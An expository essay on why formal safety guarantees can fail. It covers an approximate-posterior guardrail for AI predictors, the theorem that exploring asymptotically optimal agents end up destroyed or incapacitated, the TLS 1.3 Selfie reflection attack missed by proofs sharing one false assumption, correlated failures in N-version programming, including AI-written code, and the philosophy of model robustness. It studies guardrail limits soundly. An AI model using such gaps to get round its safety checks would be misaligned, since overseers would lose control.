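Both theorems assume that the guardrail can compute the posterior exactly, which is usually impossible. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a network to approximate the posterior for a fixed set of data. They call the predictor disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail then withholds any answer that would, by the predictor's estimate, raise the odds of a specified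 harm by too much.

Their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of data and computing power. They prove, for example, that the share of overconfident answers approaches zero as training continues. An answer is overconfident if it is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior is more than $\rho$ away from that same end. The result follows directly from their assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will meet, because an overconfident answer is off by more than $\rho/2$. They give no rate of convergence, and at any finite stage the predictor may still be overconfident about rare questions.

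If the predictor converges, and if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough, then the trained system is safe in the limit. A half-trained predictor could still be dangerous, so they also prove a bound for every training step $t$:

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The two factors come from sorting all possible predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the share within a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million at every step.

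The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that the factors are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and a disaster occurs only if it misjudges 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

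The paper presents this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the figure offers little reassurance, because the probability could be as high as 1% if one flaw in the network caused all 10,000 errors together. An experimenter could refute a low estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm the estimate.

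The bound also accounts for finite training but not for finite data. It classifies a predictor as dangerous or safe using the posterior for the actual dataset, so if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that misses it may count as safe. The 2024 theorem for dependent observations holds after any number of observations but needs an exact posterior. Neither paper proves a bound that allows for both finite training and finite data.

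### Agents that have to try everything

Unlike a predictor, which can learn from data that others have collected, many agents have to collect their own data by trying things. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for such agents, a strong guarantee in the limit can be a reason to expect disaster.

Strong asymptotic optimality is a guarantee about the gap between an agent's expected future reward and the most that any policy could expect from the same situation. In every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, this gap must approach zero over time with probability 1. Agents can meet this guarantee, at least if they give little weight to the distant future. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one such agent, Inq, which explores more when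 it expects to learn more.

Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the real environment leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, they prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many others.

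To see why, suppose an agent has opened a dangerous door five times and never opens it again. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the sixth opening brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never finds this out, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second one it falls short of the best policy forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore open the door infinitely many times. If each opening has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 1,000 openings with probability 0.004%, and all of them with probability zero.

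Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Suppose a robot opens the door at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 1,000 openings in a million steps. If it loses at most ten steps' worth of reward each time, it loses at most 1% of the total, and that share keeps shrinking as the steps continue. The robot can then find out whether the door leads somewhere good while giving up little reward. But if each opening has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it will almost certainly not last the million steps.

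The guarantee holds in both cases. Once the robot is destroyed, no policy can do better from there, so the agent counts as optimal. Without the assumption that mistakes are recoverable, the theorem is still true, but it becomes a reason to avoid the agent rather than to want it. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with assuming that noise follows a bell curve, which often makes an algorithm only slightly worse on real data. Adding a safety margin, as an engineer might for rounding errors, does not make up for ignoring permanent damage.

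An agent that simply maximises expected reward under its prior may stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to it giving 0 forever. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 drops to 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up. If the action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will never find out, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

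Cohen and colleagues' agent leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the limit, does at least as well as the mentor. On a small grid with many inescapable traps, it earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into a trap.

Their theorem about destruction is also a result in the limit, so it doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. An agent might explore so rarely that it stays unharmed for as long as it is useful. The theorem applies only to agents whose guarantee covers every computable environment. If the designers can rule out a world in which opening the door a sixth time leads to paradise, their agent can leave it shut.

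Designers can also make the recoverability assumption nearly true for a while. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents do this when they arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. Before the supervision ends, the child must learn enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

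## When every proof shares the same wrong assumption

Another model can expose a false assumption only if it doesn't rely on that assumption itself. If every model in a cross-check makes the same false assumption, the deployed system can fail even though every proof is correct. The best-documented case is TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that browsers and websites use to encrypt their connections.

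### Two models of an attacker

TLS lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network and then encrypts what they send each other. The computer that opens the connection is the client, and the one that answers is the server. Its main safety claims are secrecy, meaning an attacker cannot learn the messages, and authentication, meaning each message came from the party the recipient thinks sent it.

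*Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate* (Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi, 2017) uses both of the usual kinds of model. A symbolic model treats a key as an object that nobody can guess, and encryption as a box that opens only with the right key. The attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay, alter and invent messages. A program such as ProVerif or Tamarin then searches all possible patterns of messages for one that violates the claim. It produces a proof or an attack, unless it stops without an answer or never finishes.

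A computational model treats keys and messages as strings of bits, and the attacker as any program with a realistic amount of computing time. This attacker can guess a 256-bit key, but each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-256}$. The proof bounds the attacker's total chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. The secrecy claim is also stronger than in a symbolic model, where the attacker usually wins only by working out the whole key. In a computational model, the attacker wins by telling the key from a random string. An attacker who learned only the first bit of a key could not compute the rest, but could tell the key from half of all random strings.

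Symbolic tools can handle a large protocol with many options, but their proofs do not cover attackers who exploit a weakness in the encryption itself. Computational proofs cover such attackers but take much more work. For TLS 1.3, Bhargavan and colleagues had to split the protocol into three pieces, leave out older versions of TLS, and combine the three proofs by hand.

### What the proofs caught before release

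Researchers found attacks on earlier versions of TLS after release, engineers patched them, and researchers found more. When work on TLS 1.3 began in 2014, its designers asked researchers to analyse the protocol before publication. The designers went through 28 drafts, according to *It Takes a Village* (2025), an overview of formal work on protocols.

Cryptographers wrote computational proofs by hand for drafts 5, 9 and 10 of TLS 1.3. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues gave a symbolic proof for draft 10 in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2016). When they added a planned feature that let a server ask a client to identify itself late in a connection, they found an attack.

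Suppose Alice connects to an attacker, Charlie, who then connects to Bob. Charlie makes both conversations contain the same random numbers. When Bob asks Charlie to identify himself, Charlie passes the request to Alice, who signs a summary of her conversation with Charlie. The summary leaves out the only messages that differ between the two conversations, so her signature is also valid for Charlie's conversation with Bob, and Bob concludes that Charlie is Alice. Draft 11 added the missing messages to the summary. Someone had already suggested this change, but the designers had not known that security depended on it.

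Bhargavan and colleagues analysed draft 18 of TLS 1.3 in both a symbolic and a computational model, and produced the first machine-checked computational proof for the protocol. They found a problem with each model that the other left out. In the symbolic model, they found that a TLS 1.3 server is unsafe if it also accepts an old method of key exchange from TLS 1.2, because an attacker can use that method to forge the server's signature in TLS 1.3. The computational proof did not include TLS 1.2, but it needed an extra assumption that two particular kinds of data never turn into the same string of bits. This assumption is built into a symbolic model, where different expressions stay different unless someone specifies otherwise. Other people noticed the same problem independently, and a change in draft 19 made the assumption unnecessary.

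Bhargavan and colleagues also found an attack on two related protocols, QUIC and OPTLS, that several earlier security analyses had missed. The attack let a dishonest server pass a client's credentials on to an honest server. None of those analyses covered clients that identify themselves, so the attack violated none of their claims.

### The Selfie attack

The final version of TLS 1.3 came out in 2018. A year later, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on a mode in which two parties identify each other with a key they already share instead of with certificates.

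Suppose Alice and Bob share a key, and each can act as client or server, as in a peer-to-peer network. Alice opens a connection to Bob, but an attacker intercepts her message and sends it back to her. Alice's server software checks the message with the shared key, finds it valid and replies. The attacker sends this reply back to her too, and her client software accepts it. Alice now believes she has a secure connection to Bob, who may be offline. The attacker never learns the key. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS.

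The protocol relies on the inference that a valid message must come from someone who holds the key, and therefore from Bob. The second step is wrong because Alice holds the key too.

In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3*, Kobeissi (2019) explained how the two models for draft 18 had missed the Selfie attack. In the symbolic model, the false assumption was part of the safety property, which required only that a key authenticate the parties to whom it belonged. A client that authenticated itself to itself therefore satisfied the property. In the computational model, the assumption was part of the set-up, in which each key belonged to one client and one server. This ruled out the attack, although the TLS standard has no such rule.

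The 2017 paper had nearly stated the limitation. Bhargavan and colleagues wrote that they considered only keys created during earlier TLS connections, but that similar arguments applied to keys the parties had shared in some other way, which are the keys Selfie affects.

Drucker and Gueron extended the model behind many of the hand proofs to state the missing assumption explicitly, which changes what the theorems guarantee for such keys. People who deploy TLS then have to ensure that the assumption holds. They can include both parties' identities in each connection, require certificates as well as the key, or never give one key to more than one client and one server.

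Kobeissi argued that Selfie is no reason to think less of the proofs. The proofs targeted much more serious attacks, such as Logjam and Triple Handshake, which had broken earlier versions of TLS. Every study also stated which attacks it covered. He added that a client connected to itself will usually receive data it can't interpret, so the connection will fail. He suggested that the proofs may be why only such improbable attacks were left. But he agreed that the models should have been more comprehensive and that the designers should have caught the problem earlier.

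This is a fair defence of the researchers, but it is less reassuring for anyone who relied on their proofs agreeing. The data will make sense to Alice if every machine in the network answers the same questions. For example, a controller that asks another to confirm a sensor reading could get its own reading back and treat it as confirmation. Reflection attacks were also well known in other protocols. In *selfie attack*, a message to a mailing list about another family of protocols, Wong (2019) quotes a participant who called the problem obvious in a sense but easy for designers to overlook.

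### A second proof of KEMTLS

A large quantum computer could forge the signatures that TLS servers use to identify themselves. KEMTLS is a proposed variant of TLS 1.3 without these signatures. The client encrypts a fresh secret with the server's public key, and the server identifies itself by showing that it can decrypt the secret. The designers of KEMTLS had written computational proofs by hand. *A tale of two models* (Celi, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) added proofs in two symbolic models. One represents the messages in the same detail as they are sent over the network, and the other follows the definitions in the hand proofs as closely as possible.

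The second symbolic model exposed errors in the properties stated in the papers with the hand proofs. Those papers listed, for each key, how well it stays protected if someone later steals a long-term key and when each party can be sure of the other's identity. Some entries were too strong and at least one was too weak. In one variant, for example, the first key has no protection against later theft. Celi and colleagues describe the mistakes as minor, and the corrected papers are online. Two of the four researchers had helped design KEMTLS, so a second proof can expose mistakes even when some of the same people write it.

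Celi and colleagues adapted their more detailed model from a symbolic model of TLS 1.3 that Cremers and others published in 2017, and they found a mistake in that too. According to one lemma, the client and server end up with the same pair of keys, the first for reading and the second for writing. This was false, because the client's reading key is the server's writing key. The archived proof used the correct version, which suggests that someone edited the lemma afterwards. Proving everything in that model had taken about a week, much of it by hand, so nobody would have wanted to repeat it after a small edit.

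The model based on the hand proofs still makes the assumption that Selfie exploited. Like the hand proofs, it uses separate mathematical functions to identify clients and servers, so it cannot represent a machine that uses one certificate in both roles. Celi and colleagues knew this but kept the separate functions because a shared one made Tamarin too slow. Tamarin finished 11 basic checks in just over a minute with separate functions, but with a shared function the first ten took more than eight hours and the last had not finished after 45 hours. The more detailed model uses the same functions for both roles, so it is the better alternative to the hand proofs on this point.

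*High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes similar work on PQXDH, a protocol the messaging app Signal uses to set up keys. The symbolic analysis showed that an attacker could swap two kinds of key if both could have the same encoding. Signal's software already prevented this, but the written protocol did not require software to do so. After revising the protocol, the researchers proved it secure in both kinds of model. The whole process took a month.

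### How often separate teams make the same mistake

Software engineers have measured how often people who work separately make the same mistakes. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. If the programs fail independently, the vote is very unlikely to be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a program that others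 had already tested several million times.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if they failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the results. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, but allowed for only one of the two possible values, 0 and 180 degrees. Using two universities did not help, because every shared fault Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both. They thought that the specification was clear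 and that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates, and that they could find no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

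Voting still helped in the original experiment, where the average group of three programs gave a wrong majority on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 failures for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have been wrong on about one test in a million. Butler and Finelli of NASA add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures have to be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming independence.

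AI systems share mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. It found 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently, and traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement expected from independent failures, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

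A proof checker rules out mistaken steps, but two proofs can still rest on the same misreading of a requirement. The experiments with AI-written code suggest this is a particular risk when one AI model writes both formal statements.

### Where verified systems fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system lets several computers share data and keep it consistent. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could cause the tools to accept an incorrect program. The remaining two bugs were in the specifications.

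Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs, so the proofs prevented the errors they were meant to prevent.

The bugs in the shim layer came from false assumptions about its environment. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network returns a client's whole request. When only part of the request had arrived, the server crashed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

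Each of these systems had only one proof. A second proof based on a different model of the protocol would probably have relied on the same shim layer and so missed the same eleven bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the bugs found in CompCert, the verified compiler, were in similar places.

### Searching for shared assumptions

The first step is to list each proof's assumptions and find the ones they all share. For example, Plaut and colleagues proved two guarantees for an agent that asks a mentor for help, and both assume that the mentor always answers. The agreement between the two theorems is not evidence that the mentor will answer, so engineers have to check this another way.

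Comparing the wording of the lists can miss a shared assumption. For TLS 1.3, "each key belongs to one client and one server" would have appeared on only one list, because the symbolic model made its version of the assumption in the definition of authentication. It is safer to go through one model's assumptions and ask, for each, whether the other proof would fail if it were false. The symbolic proof would still have succeeded if one machine had used a key in both roles, so the two proofs shared the assumption in practice. The lists therefore need to include the safety property and every definition it uses.

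Some shared assumptions go unlisted because nobody thought of the alternative. To find them, engineers can list events that might happen to the real system and try to describe each one in both models. If neither model can represent an event, neither proof covers it. For example, neither the exact-arithmetic model nor the rounded-arithmetic model of the two-pixel classifier can represent a tilted stop sign. Good sources of events are accident reports, descriptions of how customers use the product, and attacks on similar systems. For TLS, a list drawn from these sources would have included reflection attacks.

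Someone outside both teams should also write the safety property, working from the original requirements without seeing either model. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two people wrote separate formal specifications and the researchers checked mathematically whether they were consistent, which revealed faults before anyone had written a program. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications in different languages, so they differed in little more than syntax. In the case of the Selfie attack, an outsider might have required that Bob take part in any connection Alice completes with him. A symbolic tool could then have found the attack, as long as its model let Alice use the key in both roles. The outsider should also have a different kind of experience from the teams, such as running or breaking into such systems, because the students at two universities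 still made the same mistakes.

Engineers should then test the deployed system in the situations that the models leave out. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that focus on the boundary between verified and unverified code, which is usually only a few hundred lines. The tools automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The test for Selfie is simpler and only requires sending a machine's own messages back to it. These tests can disprove an assumption with a single failure, but they cannot prove it.

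If a shared assumption is impractical to remove, as it was in the second model of KEMTLS, it has to become a rule for the people who run the system, such as never using the same certificate for a client and a server. The rule works only if people follow it, and Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce the equivalent rule for shared keys in TLS.

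## Whether agreement between models is evidence

Engineers may search for shared assumptions, find nothing alarming, and still have two proofs in two partly false models. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether agreement between such models is a reason to believe the result. Most of their examples come from biology, economics and climate science, where nobody can build a useful model without false assumptions.

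The biologist Richard Levins started the debate in 1966. He recommended studying one problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". According to *A strategy to what end?*, a study of Levins's paper, he called results robust when we can be confident that they do not come from an unrealistic assumption in any of the models.

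### Predators, prey and fishing

When fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, predatory fish became more common. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model that Alfred Lotka had also devised. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, writes it as

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

where $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate $r$, predators die at rate $m$, $a$ measures how readily predators catch prey, and $b$ is the number of new predators that each caught prey supports. The two populations balance when

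$$V^* = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad P^* = \frac{r}{a}$$

Fishing that kills the same share of both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$ by the same amount, so it increases the prey and reduces the predators. With $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, there are 500 prey and 100 predators. If fishing then kills both species at a rate of 0.2, there are 700 prey and 80 predators. A pause in fishing has the opposite effect, as in the Adriatic. Biologists call this result the Volterra principle.

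The model is unrealistic in several ways, such as assuming that the prey have nowhere to hide and never run short of food. If 100 prey can always hide, fishing changes the balance from 600 prey and 120 predators to 800 and 91. If the prey cannot hide but their food supports at most 2,000 of them, fishing changes the balance from 500 and 75 to 700 and 45. The Volterra principle holds in all three models. They also share negative coupling, which means that more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed up the growth of the predators.

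### Four steps from models to the world

Philosophers call what the models share the core, and the assumptions that vary from model to model the auxiliary assumptions. The argument for trusting a robust result has four steps:

1. The result follows in several models.
2. The models share a core and differ in their auxiliary assumptions, which are false.
3. So the result does not depend on those auxiliary assumptions.
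4. So the result is more likely to be true of the world.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to the last step in 1993, arguing that a derivation adds no observation. If the Volterra principle is true, a given set of fish counts is equally likely whether one model implies the principle or ten do, so the counts support it no more strongly after the tenth derivation. In *Allocating Confirmation with Derivational Robustness*, Lehtinen (2016) accepts this for direct evidence about the result, but replies that a model usually has many other results, and evidence for those may support the robust result indirectly.

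Michael Weisberg gave a more modest account in 2006. In it, researchers check that the models share a result, identify the core, and state a conditional claim that the result holds if the core is true, other things being equal. They then look for conditions under which the conditional fails. Harris quotes him as holding that this procedure helps identify such conditionals but does not confirm them. To apply the Volterra principle to the Adriatic, researchers still have to show that its fish are negatively coupled.

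### Whether the models are independent

Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2010 that agreement between models also protects against errors from auxiliary assumptions. They distinguished two kinds of false assumption. A Galilean assumption leaves out a real influence, such as the limit on the prey's food in a predator-prey model. A tractability assumption only makes the mathematics workable, such as an exact formula for how many prey a predator catches. Researchers learn something about causes when restoring a missing influence makes a result disappear. But a result that disappears when they change a convenient formula may have been only a product of that formula. Deriving the result with several formulas makes this less likely.

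Their argument relied on independence. If three methods each have a 10% chance of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all three mislead us is 0.1%. The philosopher William Wimsatt used this kind of calculation to explain why agreement is valuable. But Thompson (2026) explains in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* that Wimsatt regarded reasoning from agreement as a heuristic, a strategy that often helps but isn't guaranteed to.

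Models with a common core are rarely independent. Orzack and Sober pointed out that sharing an assumption makes models dependent. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, adds that two predator-prey models may differ in one assumption and share all their other simplifications, so discovering that one is misleading gives reason to distrust the other.

Kuorikoski and his co-authors meant a narrower condition, under which learning that the result follows from the core with one auxiliary assumption should not change our confidence that it follows from the core with another. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, reports Harris's argument that this condition also fails, because the first derivation makes it more likely that the core is responsible for the result, and therefore that the second derivation will succeed.

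Harris also explains how models differ from instruments, though it is tempting to treat them alike. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them all to be wrong. The person's weight causes the readings, so the hypothesis that the scales are right explains why they agree. But the fish in the Adriatic have no effect on what a set of equations implies, so the truth of the Volterra principle does not explain why the models agree, unless we have some reason to expect that these models would imply it if it were true.

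Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that varying the models removes "only some, not all" of the false assumptions, as *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis* quotes them. The three fish models show how much this can matter. In all of them, predators never get in one another's way. Suppose instead that crowding raises each predator's death rate from $m$ to $m + cP$. The number of predators at the balance point is still $r/a$, but the number of prey becomes

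$$V^* = \frac{m + cP^*}{ab}$$

With $c = 0.02$ and the other numbers as before, there are 2,500 prey and 100 predators. Fishing at a rate of 0.2 reduces the predators to 80 and the prey to 2,300. Fishing adds 0.2 to each predator's death rate, but the reduced crowding subtracts 0.4, so fewer prey are enough to sustain the predators. The two species are still negatively coupled. In this model, fishing increases the prey only if $c$ is less than $a$, a condition that agreement among the first three models did not reveal.

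*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts Harris's criticism of the independence condition but denies that it defeats the argument. Another derivation can increase confidence a little without independence, but high confidence requires showing that the result does not depend on any of the false assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of theoretical biology, where a slightly better-supported hypothesis is progress. It helps much less with a decision to deploy a dangerous system, which requires high confidence.

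### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach argues that agreement between results is evidence when each result rules out a rival explanation, even if the results aren't independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. To test whether they moved because they were alive, he tried powdered minerals, which jiggled too. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The experiments had too much in common to be independent, but each ruled out a rival to the explanation Einstein gave in 1905, that water molecules were colliding with the particles.

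Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, sets out Schupbach's conditions. A hypothesis and a competing hypothesis both explain the results so far, but the first strongly predicts that a new method will give the same result, and the second strongly predicts that it will not. If the new method then gives the same result, the first hypothesis gains support. The fish model with hiding places meets these conditions because it rules out the suggestion that the Volterra principle appears only when prey cannot hide.

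Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's account works only in trivial cases, because researchers who are nearly certain that the next derivation will succeed must already believe that the changed assumption is irrelevant, and so learn almost nothing. But Schupbach's condition only requires them to be nearly certain of success supposing the hypothesis is true. A biologist may think it equally likely that the core is enough to produce the result and that the result also needs prey with nowhere to hide. A new derivation that gives the prey hiding places is then certain to succeed in the first case and certain to fail in the second, so the biologist learns a great deal if it succeeds.

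Harris's deeper objection is that the jiggling and the molecules in Brown's case both belong to the world, whereas a model's result is a fact about the model. The truth of a claim about the world cannot by itself explain that result. The hypothesis under test therefore has to be that the claim is true and that both models are adequate, for reasons other than luck, for finding out whether it is true.

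Suppose two climate simulations describe clouds in incompatible ways, and both predict strong warming. If a scientist believes that at most one description can be adequate, the probability that both are adequate is zero. If the scientist believes that the difference between the descriptions is irrelevant, the second simulation was bound to agree with the first, and no rival hypothesis predicts otherwise. Harris argues that a scientist who does not know whether the difference matters is no better off, since one of the two problems must arise.

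That last step does not follow, because the undecided scientist can take the hypothesis from one possibility and the rival from the other. "Clouds make no difference and both simulations are adequate" predicts agreement, while "the first result came from how the first simulation treats clouds" predicts disagreement. The scientist gives both explanations some probability beforehand, so agreement favours the first over the second. Anyone who attempts a second proof without knowing whether it will work is in the same position.

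Even so, evidence for the conjunction may not be evidence for the claim about the world. In one of Harris's examples, an investigator does not know which of two rooms some people are in. In room A, at most one person witnessed the murder. In room B, either everyone did or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. When two people name the same suspect, the investigator has more reason to think that they are in room B and that everyone there saw the suspect do it. But it also becomes more likely that they are in room B and have agreed on a guess.

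Harris suggests another way agreement might matter. If one person in room A is certainly a witness, the more people in the room name the suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. Similarly, if many models agree, it is more likely that at least one of them is adequate. This argument works without explaining why the models agree, but researchers need some idea of which models might be adequate and how many of those they have tried. For example, a hundred fish models that leave out crowding would be little evidence about fish that crowd one another.

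Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that agreement among models can confirm a hypothesis, and that its strength as evidence depends on exactly the same factors as agreement among experiments, so models don't need a separate theory. Someone who distrusts a model can say that it would probably have given the same result even if the hypothesis were false. Lehtinen replies that repeating an experiment can provide new information, but repeating a derivation from the same assumptions cannot. This difference seems compatible with Dethier's view, since under any theory, a repetition whose result is certain beforehand should not change anyone's confidence. Rerunning the check on a machine-checked proof protects only against a fault in the computer or the checker.

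### Learning something that was already certain

Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober began the latest exchange in 2025. According to Lehtinen, they argue that existing accounts cannot show how agreement between models adds to our knowledge, because those accounts have us update on logical truths. In standard probability theory, a rational person gives every logical truth a probability of 1. "Negative coupling, together with these auxiliary assumptions, implies the Volterra principle" is a logical truth, so its probability was 1 before anyone derived it. Updating on something already certain does not change any other probability.

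The same reasoning implies that a perfectly rational person learns nothing from any proof, including a proof that an AI system is safe. Real people learn from proofs because they don't know all the consequences of their beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Garber addressed this problem for the Bayesian theory of evidence in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). McLoone, Orzack and Sober themselves invited approaches that depart from the standard theory, and Lehtinen offers one.

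Let $X$ be any component of a model, either part of the core or an auxiliary assumption. Lehtinen writes $p(R \mid X)$ for a researcher's confidence that $X$ is necessary for deriving the result $R$, given the derivations that the researcher knows. This is not the usual meaning of the notation. The usual conditional probability would be undefined for an assumption that the researcher knows to be false, because it involves dividing by zero. He then proposes two rules:

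- **Derivational Confirmation Rule:** if someone derives $R$ from a set of assumptions that includes $X$, and nobody has derived $R$ from this exact set before, then $p(R \mid X)$ rises.
- **Derivational Disconfirmation Rule:** if someone derives $R$ from a set of assumptions that does not include $X$, then $p(R \mid X)$ falls, or the confidence that $X$ is necessary drops to zero.

Volterra's first derivation raises confidence in every component, including the assumption that prey cannot hide. The derivation with hiding places reduces confidence in that assumption to zero. It raises confidence again in negative coupling, and also in the assumption that predators do not crowd one another, since both derivations use that assumption.

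The rules apply only under two conditions. The researcher must not already know that some component implies the result on its own. At least one of the dropped assumptions must also have seemed like it might be necessary, since the researcher learns nothing from dropping an assumption that everybody already considered irrelevant. The researcher learns more if they began with little confidence in the core and strongly suspected that the dropped assumption was necessary.

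The second rule reduces confidence to zero only for components that researchers had already used to derive the result in that family of models. Lehtinen's example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities, in which mild preferences for neighbours of the same race are enough to produce segregation. The model leaves out institutional racism, but that does not show that institutional racism plays no part in segregating real cities, because a result can have more than one sufficient cause. Likewise, Nayebi's framework secures shutdown without uncertainty about human goals, but that does not show that such uncertainty is useless.

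### Testing the rules on irrelevant assumptions

Suppose someone adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to the assumptions about the fish. The Volterra principle still follows, and nobody has derived it from this exact set of assumptions before. The first rule would then raise confidence that the moon's composition matters. Philosophers call this the tacking problem, because you can tack any irrelevant statement onto a successful derivation.

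Lehtinen answers that the second rule applies here too. The principle already followed without the moon, so the moon is unnecessary and the confidence that it matters is zero. The second precondition also stops tacking from raising confidence in the core, which belongs to the new set too, without justification, because nothing that seemed necessary has dropped out.

The answer depends on someone having derived the claim without the irrelevant assumption. If the assumption was there from the start, the first rule raises confidence in that assumption until someone tries a derivation without it. The proof for the two-pixel classifier made an assumption of this kind, that brightness is continuous.

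The case is harder when two assumptions look different but have something in common. Plaut and colleagues proved their guarantee for an agent with a mentor twice, once assuming a finite Littlestone dimension and once assuming a finite VC dimension and smooth inputs. If we compare these conditions by name only, the second rule would dismiss all three, since each is missing from one of the proofs. But a finite Littlestone dimension implies a finite VC dimension, so both proofs assume a finite VC dimension. If the functions in a class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, an adversary can ask about those inputs one after another and force $d$ mistakes, so the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

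Lehtinen allows for this by requiring researchers to list any shared content as a separate component. The rules then give the right answer, but somebody has to notice the shared content first.

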